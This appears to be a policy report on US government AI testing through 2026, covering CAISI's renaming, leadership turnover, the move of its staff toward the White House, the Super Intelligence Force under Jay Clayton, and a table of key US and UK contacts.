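News outlets reported that month that the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires. The institute was only a year old, so nearly all its staff were recent hires. It isn't clear how many of its testers were dismissed or chose to leave. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside scientists working with the institute, and had told them to reduce "ideological bias" instead.

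In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Under its new instructions, the center became the industry's main contact in government for testing. It kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and was also told to examine foreign models.

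The centre could still find things the labs had missed. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent would have succeeded about half the time in taking control of the computer it was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company had some interest in flattering a government partner but no reason to invent a flaw in its own product, so its account is good evidence that an agreement signed under Biden was still producing real tests eight months into Trump's term.

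In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, so the administration had extended its predecessor's method from two companies to five. CAISI's work with Anthropic also continued despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon. According to Anthropic, CAISI was testing its safeguards in June 2026, while the Pentagon's ban was in force and the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, was restricting the company's models.

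### What CAISI lost in 2026

CAISI's mandate shrank while it was adding partners. The June executive order gave the job of measuring models' hacking abilities to other agencies, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, also objected, in a letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, released on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd asked them to let CAISI carry on alongside the other agencies and to publish its research where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its most recent report on DeepSeek had appeared on 1 May.

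CAISI also kept losing its leaders. Chris Fall, the former Energy Department official who got the job after Burns, resigned on 20 July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. But the post was still empty in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If the department had planned a short appointment from the start, it had failed to find a successor in more than six months.

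Arvind Raman has been acting director of CAISI since Fall left. He was an engineering dean at Purdue University until he became director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, on 30 June, three weeks before he took on CAISI as well. A lab that wanted a senior contact at CAISI in 2026 would have had to get to know Burns, Fall and Raman within four months. The technical staff below them provided most of what continuity there was.

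Some of those staff have since moved closer to the White House. On 12 October CNA relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there to work for Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts come from different sources and both describe closer ties to the White House, but they may refer to separate arrangements. By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump dislikes the word "artificial".

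Supporters of the move think that testers who work near the president will get more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. When OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hand over unreleased models in 2024, they were dealing with a technical body inside a standards agency. Cairncross's office will now supervise some of the testers. It also decides which customers may have a model early, and it asked the labs to keep models from the British, so labs have more reason to be guarded with testers who work for it.

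### Who had the president's ear

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI and crypto czar since the start of the term, left the post in March 2026. Sriram Krishnan, the other main author of the administration's approach, was preparing to leave by the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described who was replacing them in the week after the Fable 5 shutdown.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing AI, but banks and other businesses trusted him, and he persuaded Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, that Mythos could endanger the financial system. Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI policy day to day, then helped to reopen communication with Anthropic. According to people familiar with the matter, Lutnick had been out of favour for going off message in television interviews until his letter imposing export controls "put him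 back in the game". Within the White House, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on the work of Sacks and Krishnan.

Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together. Cairncross was also about to lose his head of policy, Thomas Lind. The account relies on unnamed insiders, who may have wanted to make their own side look better, but that month's events support its main point. Amazon took its warning about Fable 5 to Bessent, whose department had no testers, and Lutnick issued the resulting order.

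A lab that had spent 2025 getting to know Sacks and Krishnan had to start again with different officials in mid-2026, even though the president and the published AI policy were the same. The change helped Anthropic in one respect, because Sacks had been among its best-known critics and a source close to the administration saw Bessent as "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. But two months after Wiles helped restore contact, the government took Anthropic's models offline.

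Sacks also remained involved, becoming co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, which Trump has since asked for a report on AI's risks. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still advise the president. By September, Sacks was supporting Amodei and Altman's warnings about the technology and their idea of a slowdown, and he told the companies they could slow down without anyone else's permission.

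### Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

The AI czar's post stayed empty for about half a year. On 4 October Trump gave it to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who will also lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

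Clayton was a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later ran the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan. He had been intelligence chief only since the summer and has no background in the technology industry. He can't judge a lab's technical claims, but he can call on intelligence staff who can, including those at the National Security Agency. If a lab tells him that a foreign state is about to catch up, he can have the claim checked, as the officials who heard Altman's story about China did in 2017.

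Clayton has another full-time job, though, and intelligence agencies publish little. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the appointment shows the administration treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this makes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights a lower priority.

Trump also chose Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor and Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and Bessent. These lists omit Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios, who had handled much of the government's business with the labs since the spring. The lists may be incomplete, and all three officials kept their posts.

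The force reports to Trump and Wiles, and has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government. If that period started with Trump's announcement, the report would be due around the start of February 2027. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force's charter tells it to review how the government receives reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements that need no new legal powers. The review could therefore give labs an agreed office to call and a form to fill in, but it probably couldn't require them to use either.

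### The main contacts in December 2026

| Person | Post | Part in dealings with the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | British prime minister | Speaks to the labs' leaders and chairs the AI committee |
| Kanishka Narayan | British AI minister | Negotiated the return of early access |
| Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Directors, UK AISI | Run the tests and brief the prime minister |
| Jay Clayton | US director of national intelligence | Coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies |
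| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Receives the force's reports with Trump |
| Scott Bessent | US Treasury secretary | Speaks for the banks' concerns and belongs to the force |
| Sean Cairncross | US National Cyber Director | Clears early customers and is due to supervise some CAISI staff |
| Michael Kratsios | US president's science adviser | Is due to supervise some CAISI staff with Cairncross |
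| Arvind Raman | Acting director, CAISI | Heads the centre that holds the testing agreements |

The British list of contacts is shorter, and each contact has a distinct job. In Washington, a lab with bad news about a model could reasonably call Clayton, Cairncross, Bessent or CAISI, and no published rule specifies which. Clayton formally coordinates the others, and some agencies have already organised themselves around him. On 5 November the Justice Department set up a task force to stop criminals and foreign states from misusing AI, and said it would work with him, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

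It is harder to tell whether Clayton actually controls the contacts. The last known messages in which officials cleared trusted partners date from 17 September, before his appointment, and went through Cairncross's office. Nobody has reported a meeting between Clayton and a lab's chief executive since he took over, though one could easily have stayed private.

Another change is due in January 2027, when Democrats take over the congressional majorities they won in November. Engadget expects them to investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration over the past two years. Committee chairs can demand documents and testimony that a minority could only request, so executives and officials who relied on private calls in 2026 may have to describe those calls under oath.
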